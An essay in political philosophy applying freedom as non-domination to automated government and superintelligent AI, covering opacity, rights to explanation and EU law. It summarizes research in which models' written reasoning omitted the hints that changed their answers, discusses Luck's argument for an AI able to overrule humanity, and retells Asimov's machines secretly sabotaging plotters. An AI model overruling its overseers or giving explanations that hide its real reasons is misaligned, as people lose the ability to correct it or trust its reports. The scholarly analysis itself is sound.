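In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty from positive liberty. A person has negative liberty to the extent that other people do not stop her from doing what she could otherwise do. Positive liberty is self-mastery, which a person can lack even if nobody interferes with her. For example, a compulsive gambler lacks it if she goes to the casino every night wishing she had stayed at home.

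Berlin distrusted positive liberty because rulers could use it to justify coercion. If the gambler's true self wants to stay at home, a ruler who locks her in can claim to be setting her free, and he can later use the same argument to control her religion. Berlin preferred negative liberty, which depends on how much a government interferes with people, not on who governs them. He accepted the awkward consequence that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects much more personal freedom than a democracy leaves its citizens.

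In a 1793 essay usually called *Theory and Practice*, Immanuel Kant argued that a government that treats its subjects as a father treats small children, deciding for them what will make them happy, is the greatest despotism imaginable. He held that people may seek happiness in their own way as long as they leave others the same freedom. This is a good objection to a despot who closes a trade because he thinks it bad for the people in it, but a weaker one to Isaiah Berlin's despot, who seldom interferes although he could. Kant also did not want subjects to be able to check their ruler, since he denied that they had any right to resist even a bad one.

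The third idea of freedom is non-domination. On this view, a person is dominated, and therefore unfree, when someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if they never use it. Philosophers call this republican freedom, after the Roman republic. Matthew Hamilton notes in *Digital Domination* (2025) that Machiavelli and John Locke used the idea against the political powers of their day, and that early feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft extended it to men's power over women.

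The historian Quentin Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* starts from the philosopher Gerald MacCallum's claim that there is only one concept of freedom, because freedom is always somebody's freedom from some constraint to do or become something. Even if MacCallum is right, people can disagree about what counts as a constraint. In Berlin's account of negative liberty, a person is constrained by what others do to her, while in the republican account she is also constrained by what they could do to her if they chose.

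### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop the republican theory, argues from the case of a slave whose master is kind.

1. The master lets the slave do as she likes and never interferes with her.
2. She is still a slave, so she is not free.
3. Her unfreedom therefore can't consist in interference, because there isn't any.
4. What she lacks is protection. Her master could interfere whenever he chose, and he would pay no price for it.
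5. Living under such a power makes a person unfree, even if its holder never uses it.
6. A despot has this power over his subjects, however kind he is.
7. His subjects are therefore unfree.

Pettit supports the fifth step by extending an argument of Berlin's. Thomas Hobbes had held that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants. Berlin replied that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. Berlin found this absurd and, comparing a person's options to doors, concluded that freedom requires the doors to be open even if the person doesn't want to go through them. Pettit adds a door-keeper who will shut a door on anyone he dislikes. If open doors were enough for freedom, a person could make herself free by "toadying and fawning" until the door-keeper liked her. Pettit finds this just as absurd and concludes that freedom requires that there be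 no such door-keeper.

Flattery is also common in real life. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of someone who heaps praise on a bad-tempered husband or wife to keep the peace. The bad-tempered spouse has forbidden nothing and so has not interfered, yet the other spouse is always watching their face. Mill's subjects, who can keep their newspapers and town councils only as long as the ruler allows it, would have a similar reason to be careful about what they print.

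A slave's flattery is better evidence against an ordinary master than against a perfectly kind one. If everyone knows that the master will never punish anybody, a slave has no reason to flatter him. To object to such a master, Pettit has to rely on the claim that the master's power alone makes the slave unfree.

Pettit does not think that all interference dominates. In his example, an alcoholic asks a friend to lock the drinks cupboard and can get the key back by giving a day's notice, so the friend is carrying out the alcoholic's wishes. Similarly, a state can tax and punish people without dominating them if they control how it does so. Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022), which summarizes Pettit's account before applying it to computers, lists several parts of this control. Citizens have an equal influence, through their votes, on who makes the laws. Individuals and groups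 can also contest particular decisions, because otherwise the majority would be their master. Officials rely only on reasons that every citizen could accept.

Pettit offers two rough tests of whether people have enough control. People pass the "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. They pass the "tough luck" test if someone who loses out can put it down to bad luck rather than a hostile will. A benefits claimant can call it tough luck if she is refused under a published rule that applies to everyone and that she could appeal against, but not if the official refused her for being rude.

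### One per cent and five per cent

Suppose a person faces 1,000 choices in a year, such as where to live, what to read and whether to open a shop. A kind despot blocks 1% of them, while an accountable government, which has more rules on matters such as planning permission and seat belts, blocks 5%.

| | Kind despot | Accountable government |
|---|---|---|
| Choices blocked | 10 | 50 |
| Choices left open | 990 | 950 |
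| Open choices that someone could close at will | 990 | 0 |

The despot ranks higher on non-interference because his subject can do 40 more things, but lower on non-domination because she can do each of the 990 only because he allows it. The zero in the table is idealised, since no real government is so well controlled.

A defender of non-interference thinks the example shows how odd the republican view is. On that view, a woman who can do more of what she wants is less free, and 50 real prohibitions are less serious than 990 that may never come. Pettit would accept that the 50 prohibitions restrict her. In his terms, laws that people control "condition" their freedom, as bad weather or lack of money does, but only domination "compromises" it. For him, the example shows that counting a person's options leaves out who has the power to take them away.

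Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, in separate chapters of *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008), defend a more careful version of the view that freedom is non-interference. They hold that a person's freedom depends on how likely other people are to leave her able to act, so the chance that a despot will change his mind already reduces her freedom. Suppose a despot blocks 1% of her choices while he is kind, but there is a 2% chance that he turns cruel and blocks 60%. She should then expect him to block 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 2.2%, of her choices, which is still less than the 5% an accountable government blocks. If the chance of his turning cruel is above about 6.8%, she is freer under the accountable government even by Carter and Kramer's measure.

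A kind despot looks much worse once we consider who might succeed him. If one in four of his possible heirs would be cruel, a subject should expect the next ruler to block nearly 16% of her choices. People who care only about interference therefore have good reason to oppose nearly every actual despotism. They disagree with Pettit about the unusual ruler whose kindness is reliable.

Carter and Kramer also answer the argument from flattery, saying that freedom depends on which actions a person can perform in combination. A slave who must flatter her master might be able to go to market or to insult him, but she can't do both if he would lock her up for the insult. Her need to flatter is therefore already a loss of negative liberty.

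That reply seems right, but it doesn't cover someone who is naturally charming. She never wanted to insult anyone, and her master adores her. By Carter and Kramer's measure, her charm has made her freer because it has made him more likely to let her do as she pleases. They can accept this without contradiction. Pettit thinks their measure attributes her freedom to the wrong thing, because she is relying on his affection where a free person would rely on the law.

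Kramer's best example is a gentle giant, so strong and clever that he could enslave the nearby villagers, who finds the idea repugnant and lives quietly in a cave. Kramer doubts that the giant's birth made anyone less free. The example suggests that the ability to overpower people is not enough for domination. But a despot, unlike the giant, also holds an office, issues orders and expects obedience.

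Carter and Kramer probably give the better account of how many options people can expect to have, but their measure omits whether people hold those options by right or by favour. A kind despot's subjects hold theirs only by favour, so they lack standing, however many options he allows them. Whether this counts as a loss of freedom depends partly on the definition of freedom.

### Whether fellow citizens are masters too

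If a ruler's power matters even when the ruler is kind, so does the power of ordinary people acting together. Any fifty of a woman's neighbours could break into her house tonight and carry her off. They are decent people and won't, but by this reasoning their decency doesn't remove the danger.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson (2017) presents a dilemma in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. If the people can't resist their government, it dominates them. If they can resist it, they are also strong enough together to overpower any single person, so they dominate each individual. Republican freedom therefore requires citizens both to have this power and to lack it, which Simpson calls a contradiction. Kolodny similarly argues that possible coalitions are everywhere, so a person whose freedom required that no one could ever gang up on her would never be free.

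Pettit has replied to both critics. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit describe Simpson's charge as a clash between requiring the law to robustly protect individuals and requiring the people to work as a team to control the state that makes the law. A republican can answer that teaming up to control the state is very different from teaming up against an individual. If a government cancels an election, everybody sees it at once, and each person has reason to expect that others will come out to protest. No public signal would bring thousands of strangers together against one law-abiding woman, and anyone who tried to gather them would face the police and most of the town. A crowd that could act if its members all happened to agree does not yet have a will that anyone is subject to.

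This answer works for a woman whom nobody has any reason to hate, but less well for members of a despised minority, because their neighbours and the police may share that contempt. Pettit gives individuals the power to contest decisions as well as the vote because minorities need protection from the majority, but somebody still has to enforce a court's ruling.

A republican can also stop demanding complete freedom. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), which answers Kolodny's later challenge to the place of freedom in republican theory, holds that any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom. Freedom can then be a matter of degree, and the impossibility of complete freedom is no worse a problem than the impossibility of perfect health.

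But if a coalition of neighbours is harmless because it is so unlikely to form, the republican is relying on probability again, and Carter and Kramer will ask why it can excuse the neighbours but not the despot. The republican has to reply that the harm is unlikely for different reasons. Laws, habits and other people restrain the neighbours, while only the despot's own preferences restrain him. The distinction is real, but someone who doesn't already care about standing may see little reason to think it matters.

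### Officials, systems and their owners

Domination, like social superiority, seems to require somebody with power over others. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram use this feature of Pettit's theory to argue that automating government could make people freer.

Sparks and Jayaram start from a weakness in the rule of law. Officials have to decide which rule fits a case and what a vague phrase means, and they can dominate people wherever they have this discretion. Their example is the power of police to search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Citizens may have had an equal say in adopting this standard, and they may be able to complain after a search. But the phrase is vague and courts often defer to the officer, so the decision to search is largely his. Pettit could reply that somebody has to apply the law and that unavoidable discretion is not objectionable, but Sparks and Jayaram answer that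 automation has made this discretion avoidable.

They argue that an automated system removes domination in three ways. It has no will for anyone to be subject to. It applies the same rules to each case, so people can learn the rules and plan around them. And it has no moods, so nobody needs to flatter it. A benefits claimant would no longer have to worry about which official she gets or what mood he is in.

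An obvious objection is that an automated system still carries out the will of whoever set it up. Sparks and Jayaram accept this in the case of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, if customers had no say in its design and can't contest the result. They think even this has some advantage over a banker who decides as he pleases, because the bank must settle its criteria in advance and can't adjust them for each applicant. But they require more of a public system. The people's representatives, or officials to whom they delegate, must put it in place, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it may give weight only to factors that everyone could accept.

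If forty officials each handle 250 claims, a spiteful one can harm at most 250 people, and he can pick them out by name. If one automated system replaces the officials, whoever sets its threshold affects all 10,000 claimants but may never learn who any of them are. Each claimant is then safer from spite, but the group is more exposed to a single decision, which is consistent with Lazar's point about computing. Automation is a clear gain for claimants only if they have some control over that decision.

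Vague rules cause another problem. If the law gives support to people with "substantial difficulty" in washing, someone must decide what counts as substantial. A programmer may write a cut-off into the code, or a machine-learning model may derive one from past cases. Either way, the discretion moves from the official at the counter into the system, where the claimant may find it harder to locate.

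Hamilton gives the republican reply, starting with a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that ring advertisements will not appear on other screens and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour for fear of what the advertising system will do, which he cannot control. Hamilton compares him to the slave who flatters her master. But changing one's behaviour for fear of something uncontrollable is not enough to show domination, because people also do this with the weather, which dominates no one. If the shopper is under anybody's power, it is that of the companies that run the system and could change it at any time.

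Hamilton's political examples are better because each involves a person or a company. Elon Musk, who owns the platform X, complied with Turkish leaders' demands to censor some content before an important election. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, blocked his access to stop the bid. Hamilton allows that this may well have been sensible, but a private company was still trying to decide what kind of candidate voters could have. Voters could not vote the executives out in either case. Hamilton also does not think people can protect themselves by leaving the platforms, since they will still live under the politicians everyone else elects.

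Hamilton calls his argument complementary to Sparks and Jayaram's, and he is mostly right. They describe conditions under which automated systems would not dominate people, and he describes powerful systems that fail those conditions. He is more pessimistic than they are about national governments, which he thinks are too slow and too small to control multinational companies, so he wants institutions above the level of the state. In both papers, software dominates people in Pettit's sense only when a person or an organisation is behind it, although Hamilton often writes as if software could dominate people on its own.

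Some republicans reject the assumption that domination needs a will. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but the courts would punish him properly only for attacking the man. She concludes that he dominates women but not men, because of the laws and attitudes around him. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao similarly thinks slavery is wrong because the law ranks one person below another. On views like theirs, a system can dominate people by assigning them an inferior status. Software that treated every claimant from one district as a suspected fraudster would do this more consistently than prejudiced officials, who sometimes make exceptions.

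Sparks and Jayaram worry that automation takes away a claimant's influence over whoever decides her case. If she blames or resents an official, he may feel it and soften, so he is vulnerable to her opinion even though he has power over her. Resenting a computer program achieves nothing, and its designer is far away and can say that he didn't foresee her case. They suggest that this exchange of judgements may be a necessary part of living as equals, but admit that they are not sure. Many claimants would probably give it up for a correct decision that arrived on time.

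Their argument also applies only to systems without anything like a will. They set aside highly advanced AI as remote from their concerns, which was easier to do in 2022 than now.

### A perfect system that nobody can alter

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would be a disaster for human freedom even if researchers succeeded in making it friendly, because people would live like a kind owner's pets. A superintelligence might listen to people as carefully as a democratic government has to, but they could not remove it if it failed to convince them, as citizens can remove a government.

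Sparrow argues that even if a friendly AI never wanted to harm people, they would still depend on what it wants, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, its designers would have to make it incapable of ever wanting to act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a system with desires fixed in this way would count as an agent.

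Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that decent people can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. He also applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and no one could remove him, so anyone it convinces should hope that there is no God, yet many people who value freedom hope there is one.

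Luck concludes that people should not want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to wipe out every rival civilisation. An AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can overrule people stops it. Luck prefers the AI that can overrule people, even though it dominates them. He adds that parents rightly have power over their children.

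These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but people may still lose something by accepting it. Luck agrees that people under his ideal AI would have lost some freedom, and Sparrow agrees that becoming an AI's pet might sometimes be worth it. They disagree about how serious the loss is. The example of parents supports Sparrow more than Luck admits, because children grow up and courts can remove them from bad parents.

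Luck's overruling AI still makes choices. Suppose instead that a system is perfectly benevolent, its goals are permanently fixed, and nobody can alter it, including its builders. Carter and Kramer would have nothing to object to if it rarely interfered, since it could never turn cruel. Pettit's theory is harder to apply because two of its ideas lead to different conclusions. Domination requires someone who could interfere at will, and this system cannot choose to act differently, so people would have no reason to flatter it or fear a change in its behavior. But the people who live under it do not control it, and for Pettit popular control is what makes a government's interference compatible with freedom.

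Such a system seems not to dominate anyone, or to do so only in a stretched sense, since it would be more like a climate than a king. But people living under it would still have lost self-government, and Kant would still object if it chose their happiness for them. Suppose that after a century most of them come to believe that eating animals is a grave wrong, but the system's fixed idea of the good gives animals little weight. They could change their own diets but not the policy. Sparrow warns that locking in a machine's motives also makes its idea of people's interests more likely to diverge from their own.

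Sparks and Jayaram report that Kolodny writes favourably of laws inherited from the dead, because the dead are nobody's social superiors. The builders of the perfect system would eventually die too, and their descendants would then live under the builders' decisions without having the builders as superiors. But those descendants could not repeal the system the way a parliament can repeal a law passed generations earlier.

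## Decisions that people cannot understand

A right to contest a decision is useful only to people who can work out what might be wrong with it. Suppose a disabled woman receives a refusal letter that gives only her score, 41, and the score she needed, 50. She has a right to appeal, but she doesn't know what to argue because she can't understand the grounds for the decision.

### Danaher's argument

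Danaher's 2016 argument about opacity has three steps.

1. Legitimate public procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled his argument on Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by the wise. Estlund argues that rulers must justify their power in terms that the people under it can accept. Wise rulers may fail this requirement because they know more than they can put into words. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail it.

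He distinguishes opacity from the more familiar concern that governments and companies collect people's data covertly. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms operators store customer data for up to two years, because it interfered too seriously with privacy. But claimants who willingly hand over every record the benefits office uses could still have no idea how the office got from those records to a refusal.

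Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Warehouse workers traditionally grouped similar items together, so anyone who knew the scheme could find anything. Under "chaotic storage", software sends each barcoded item to any shelf with room, and a kettle may end up beside a novel. This reduces waste and moves stock faster, but no worker could find the kettle unaided, so staff follow routes plotted by the software. They understand the purpose of the system but can't follow how it works.

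Danaher fears that public administration will also become too hard for people to understand, through a series of sensible steps that begins with systems they can easily follow. Errors there would, if anything, be harder to spot than in the warehouse, where a worker who reaches the shelf can see whether the kettle is there. A claimant who is given a score of 41 can't tell from the number whether it is correct.

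Danaher thinks that respecting citizens as moral equals requires more than telling them what a program is for. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, for example, he thinks taxpayers should also be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses. He doesn't expect them to understand every line of code.

He gives three reasons why this is difficult. First, companies protect their software as a trade secret, and agencies keep their criteria secret so that people can't game them. Second, machine-learning systems derive their own rules from past cases, and their programmers often can't say why a system produces a particular output. Third, programs run on top of other programs written by different teams, so the result depends on how they all interact.

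When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of the risks, but kept the training data and the size of the model secret. Lazar argues that learned models are hard to follow even without secrecy, because they weigh relations among huge numbers of variables and those relations can change abruptly. Under a simple points formula, an extra £100 of savings might always lower a claimant's score by one point. In a learned model, the same £100 might raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on her age and postcode.

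A legislature could end much of the secrecy if it were willing to fight the companies over it. It can't make a complicated model simple, but it can forbid a benefits office to use one.

### Why not refuse such systems

The writer Evgeny Morozov wants people to resist rule by algorithm, by sabotage if necessary. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the technologies that supply the data are everywhere and people have largely stopped noticing them. His main objection is that resistance could do harm. Understaffed tax offices miss evasion that a program could find by comparing financial records, and that money would have paid for public services. In some fields, statistical predictions have proved more accurate than expert judgement.

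Automation may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities from unconscious bias. He suspects that some people dislike automated profiling because they belong to a majority that human officials would treat leniently. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem. He concludes that a society has to weigh people's loss of understanding against better results and fairer treatment.

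An opaque system is sometimes no more accurate than a simple formula. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Both were right about two-thirds of the time, although COMPAS can use 137 pieces of information. A court that used COMPAS for its accuracy was therefore accepting opacity for no benefit. For other tasks, such as reading medical scans, no simple formula is nearly as accurate as a learned model, and refusing to use the opaque system would mean missing some tumours.

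### Four ways to keep people involved

If society keeps these systems, it might still find a way for people to understand and influence what they do. Danaher considers four proposals for doing this and thinks none is enough by itself.

The most ordinary remedy is human review. A European directive of 1995 already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz would also require agencies to tell people when a system has singled them out, show them the evidence and the logic, and let them appeal to an impartial adjudicator. But a reviewer can't properly check the decisions of a system that no human can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, claimants and judges will have to take their word for what it does, and Danaher thinks this replaces rule by algorithm with rule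 by experts (epistocracy). Even a reviewer who understands the system may just approve whatever it recommends.

Danaher proposed cognitive enhancement in an earlier paper, suggesting that drugs or brain implants might help citizens absorb more information and reason with less bias. He now argues that modest enhancement would narrow the gap between people but wouldn't bring anyone close to following a calculation over billions of data points. The technology would also have to arrive in time, reach people who aren't rich, and come with a good deal of public education.

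A third proposal is for citizens to monitor those who monitor them, which Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable cameras, calls "sousveillance", or watching from below. Citizens who record their dealings with officials can use the recordings as evidence in complaints. A recording would help a claimant whose caseworker denied that she had mentioned her illness, but she couldn't use it to find out why a model had given the illness so little weight, because it contains only what happened in the room.

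Finally, each citizen could have a personal AI partner to analyse the systems that affect her. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would still hold most of the data, and that she would depend on whoever built her partner. He also doubts that she would understand the systems any better. In the years before he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but highly ranked players could handicap their teams by overruling the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. A citizen might likewise get better results by doing what her partner recommends, without understanding why.

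Some philosophers think that a notebook or a phone can literally be part of a person's mind, in which case a machine partner's understanding might count as the person's own. Danaher replies that political participation requires conscious understanding, whereas someone who uses a calculator gets the right answer without being aware of the steps. He also considers merging human brains with machines, but finds the idea speculative and wonders whether there would still be individual citizens afterwards.

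He thinks a combination might work better. The law could allow only systems that very capable humans can review, and enhancement could bring more citizens up to that level. But he is much less confident about enhancement than about the law.

### Systems that give reasons

Danaher wrote before people could talk to an AI system about almost anything. A claimant can now paste her refusal letter into a chatbot, ask what the regulations mean and have it draft an appeal. She doesn't have to build the partner or own a large dataset, although she still depends on the company that runs it. The chatbot can help her with the rules, but it has no access to the council's model, so any reasons it gives for her score are guesses.

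The council could instead use a system that answers questions about its own decisions. Claimants would then get reasons in plain language, but those might not be the reasons that produced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

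*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compares a small model's account of how it did a sum with measurements of what happened inside it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

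Both experiments used models that are well over a year old, and neither concerned benefits claims, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The problem could persist anyway, because a model can learn to write good explanations without learning to describe its own workings. Researchers can examine those workings directly, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the methods that work on commercial models pick out individual features and don't explain whole decisions.

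People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and none mentioned the pair's position.

A council can test a system's explanation in a way that it can't test an official's. If the stated reason for a refusal is that the claimant has too much in savings, the council can rerun the claim with lower savings and see whether the result changes. An official who rechecks the file will remember the first decision. So a conversational system could make Danaher's fourth proposal more useful, provided that somebody independent runs such tests and claimants don't have to rely on how convincing the explanation sounds.

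### Whether opacity is the real wrong

If officials often can't explain their decisions either, it seems odd to object only to machines. Vredenburgh (2022) agrees in *The Right to Explanation*, and objects to unexplained decisions by both. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a bureaucracy without computers arrests and executes a man who never learns the charge. Danaher similarly treats deference to human experts as a compromise that people should escape if they can, and worries that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and citizens.

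Another reply is that opacity isn't wrong in itself. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy on the subject. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, does engage with it and argues that Danaher oversimplifies. In Volkov's view, opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the government's obligations to the public. But an algorithmic decision-maker doesn't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards meant for human rulers apply less strongly to it, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

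Volkov's point changes little at the benefits office, because the council owes claimants a fair hearing and can't escape that duty by buying software, any more than it could by hiring a caseworker who refuses to speak. His argument is more troubling in the case of Lechterman's algocrat, which governs by its own judgement. If nobody controls the algocrat and it has no duties itself, its opacity may not breach anyone's duty.

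Lazar's account of explanation may supply part of the missing argument, since it concerns what gives a ruler authority. He argues that those who govern in important matters must meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether they are being governed legitimately and by the right people. In his view, citizens who can't know what they are authorising have not really authorised it, just as a patient who doesn't know what she is agreeing to has not really consented.

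Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by lot, using a computer that notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Lazar thinks the constable has no authority because he can't prove his appointment, even though the town meant to give him that authority.

Lazar's example is less decisive than he suggests. If a lost record turned up a week later, many people would say that the constable had been real all along but couldn't prove it. On that view, authority can exist in secret, though publicity affects when people can reasonably be expected to obey it. Lazar argues more convincingly that citizens who can't tell how they are being governed don't know when to withdraw their authorisation.

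Lazar also concludes from this that the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, whereas most writers think of the person whom a decision affects. A claimant who was not entitled to support may have little to complain about if an improper process refused her, since the result was right. Her fellow citizens still have a complaint, because somebody is using public power in a way they never authorised. The council therefore has to be able to explain the system well enough for a competent citizen to judge whether it is legitimate, but it doesn't have to explain every letter to everyone.

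### What an explanation is for

Vredenburgh starts with how such decisions affect individuals. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a computer model to identify poorly performing teachers, and the school system used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, and the company that developed it kept it private. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why.

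Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to stand up for themselves in institutions they can't avoid. She calls this informed self-advocacy, and it includes having some influence on the rules, planning one's life around them and getting mistakes corrected. A teacher who doesn't know what the model rewards can't do any of these things. To influence the rules or challenge a decision, she needs to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs to know what generally leads to the results that the rule rewards.

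Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough for a person to challenge a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs that he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father with legal training. Someone who learns only her score is unlikely to know what the test is supposed to measure, or whether it does so well.

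A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one tailored to her case would be expensive to produce and hard for her to follow. To meet this objection, Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and giving people free access to experts who can help them. Her example is an Australian program that searched for overpaid benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The program would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income and received benefits, and would calculate that she owed money. Someone who knew the general method could find this mistake without seeing the code.

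That works less well for a learned model, which may not have a general method simple enough to state. Vredenburgh suggests that engineers build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that it gives the same outputs. But if the two models agree on 95% of 10,000 claims, 500 people will get an explanation that doesn't fit their result. These may well be people with unusual circumstances, who are most likely to need an explanation.

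### Explained and still imposed

Knowing how to satisfy a rule doesn't give people any control over it. Pamuk develops this objection in *Beyond Transparency* through counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the result. For example, an immigration service might tell an applicant that she would have got a residence permit if she'd had more money in the bank.

Such explanations are easy to understand, help the applicant get what she wants, and don't require the agency to reveal its model. But she can't judge whether the requirement is sensible. Other changes might also have worked, such as spending more days in the country, so whoever chooses which change to mention has some power over how she lives.

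Pamuk's most serious example is child protection, where some agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Parents might learn from such a system that to keep their child they must give up alcohol, get psychiatric treatment or move house. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk writes that "empowering subjection is still subjection," since the explanation would increase both the parents' power to keep their child and the state's power over everything else in their lives.

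Pamuk acknowledges that a human social worker can make the same demands. But parents can argue with the social worker, who is also more likely to ask for things whose purpose they can see. Automation also creates a feedback effect, because people who follow the system's advice fit its patterns better and make it look more accurate.

Publishing all the technical details wouldn't solve this either. Pamuk thinks it would mostly empower AI experts at private companies, since few other people could use the information. She wants governments to justify the whole system in ordinary language, including who benefits, who bears the burdens and which political standards it is supposed to meet. The public could then dispute those choices and hold the decision-makers responsible for them.

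Her proposal is close to Lazar's, and it would improve the benefits office more than better refusal letters would. But better letters would still matter, because a claimant who needs rent money this month can't wait for a public debate about the scoring system. A letter telling her that she should have sent a second medical certificate may be exactly what she needs.

### The legal right to an explanation

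European law gives people some of what Vredenburgh wants. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret,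 it would have to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, so Pamuk's objection applies. The customer would learn how to get a phone contract, but not whether the company's criteria were reasonable.

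The data protection rule is also limited to fully automated decisions, although the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some decisions even if an official made the final choice. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, people seriously affected by a decision based on such a system will be able to demand that the organisation using it explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so a European claimant with a score of 41 could use this right.

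Lazar and Pamuk want the public to receive a justification of the whole system, but neither law provides one. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to give a good deal of technical information to the organisations that use their systems, but not to the people affected.

### When nobody can judge the decision-maker

All these explanations assume that somebody can understand them. Rost discusses the case of an AI system so much more capable than people that they can't follow its reasoning or assess its competence. He argues that theories of government assume a rough "cognitive comparability" between rulers and the people they govern. Pettit, for instance, wants citizens to be able to contest arbitrary interference, which they can do only if they recognise it.

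Raz's theory may seem better suited to such a ruler, because people can judge from the results whether they do better by obeying. In the same way, people can see that a chess program wins without understanding how it plays. But Rost points out that people must still be able to assess the ruler's record. This is easy in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but much harder when a government gives up growth now for some benefit in fifty years.

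Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* retells Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), which shows how a machine's track record could become useless as evidence. Four supercomputers run the world economy and appear to make expensive mistakes. The machines turn out to have made them deliberately, to harm a few powerful people who are plotting against them. An auditor who counted these mistakes as failures would have misjudged the machines. But if people excuse every apparent failure as part of a plan too clever for them to understand, nothing the machines do could count against them.

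Rost tests the idea of a superintelligence with a limited mandate against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and the ability to cope with stress. He finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might deal with the problems of scope and stress, but he doesn't think they could make incomprehensible reasons public or end the domination that comes with a permanent gap in ability. He says these two problems need new theory.

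He also finds that the safeguards would weaken together. Members of parliament may not understand a central bank's models, but they can call on auditors, judges and rival economists who do. All of these people would struggle to understand a superintelligence, so adding more of them would not help much.

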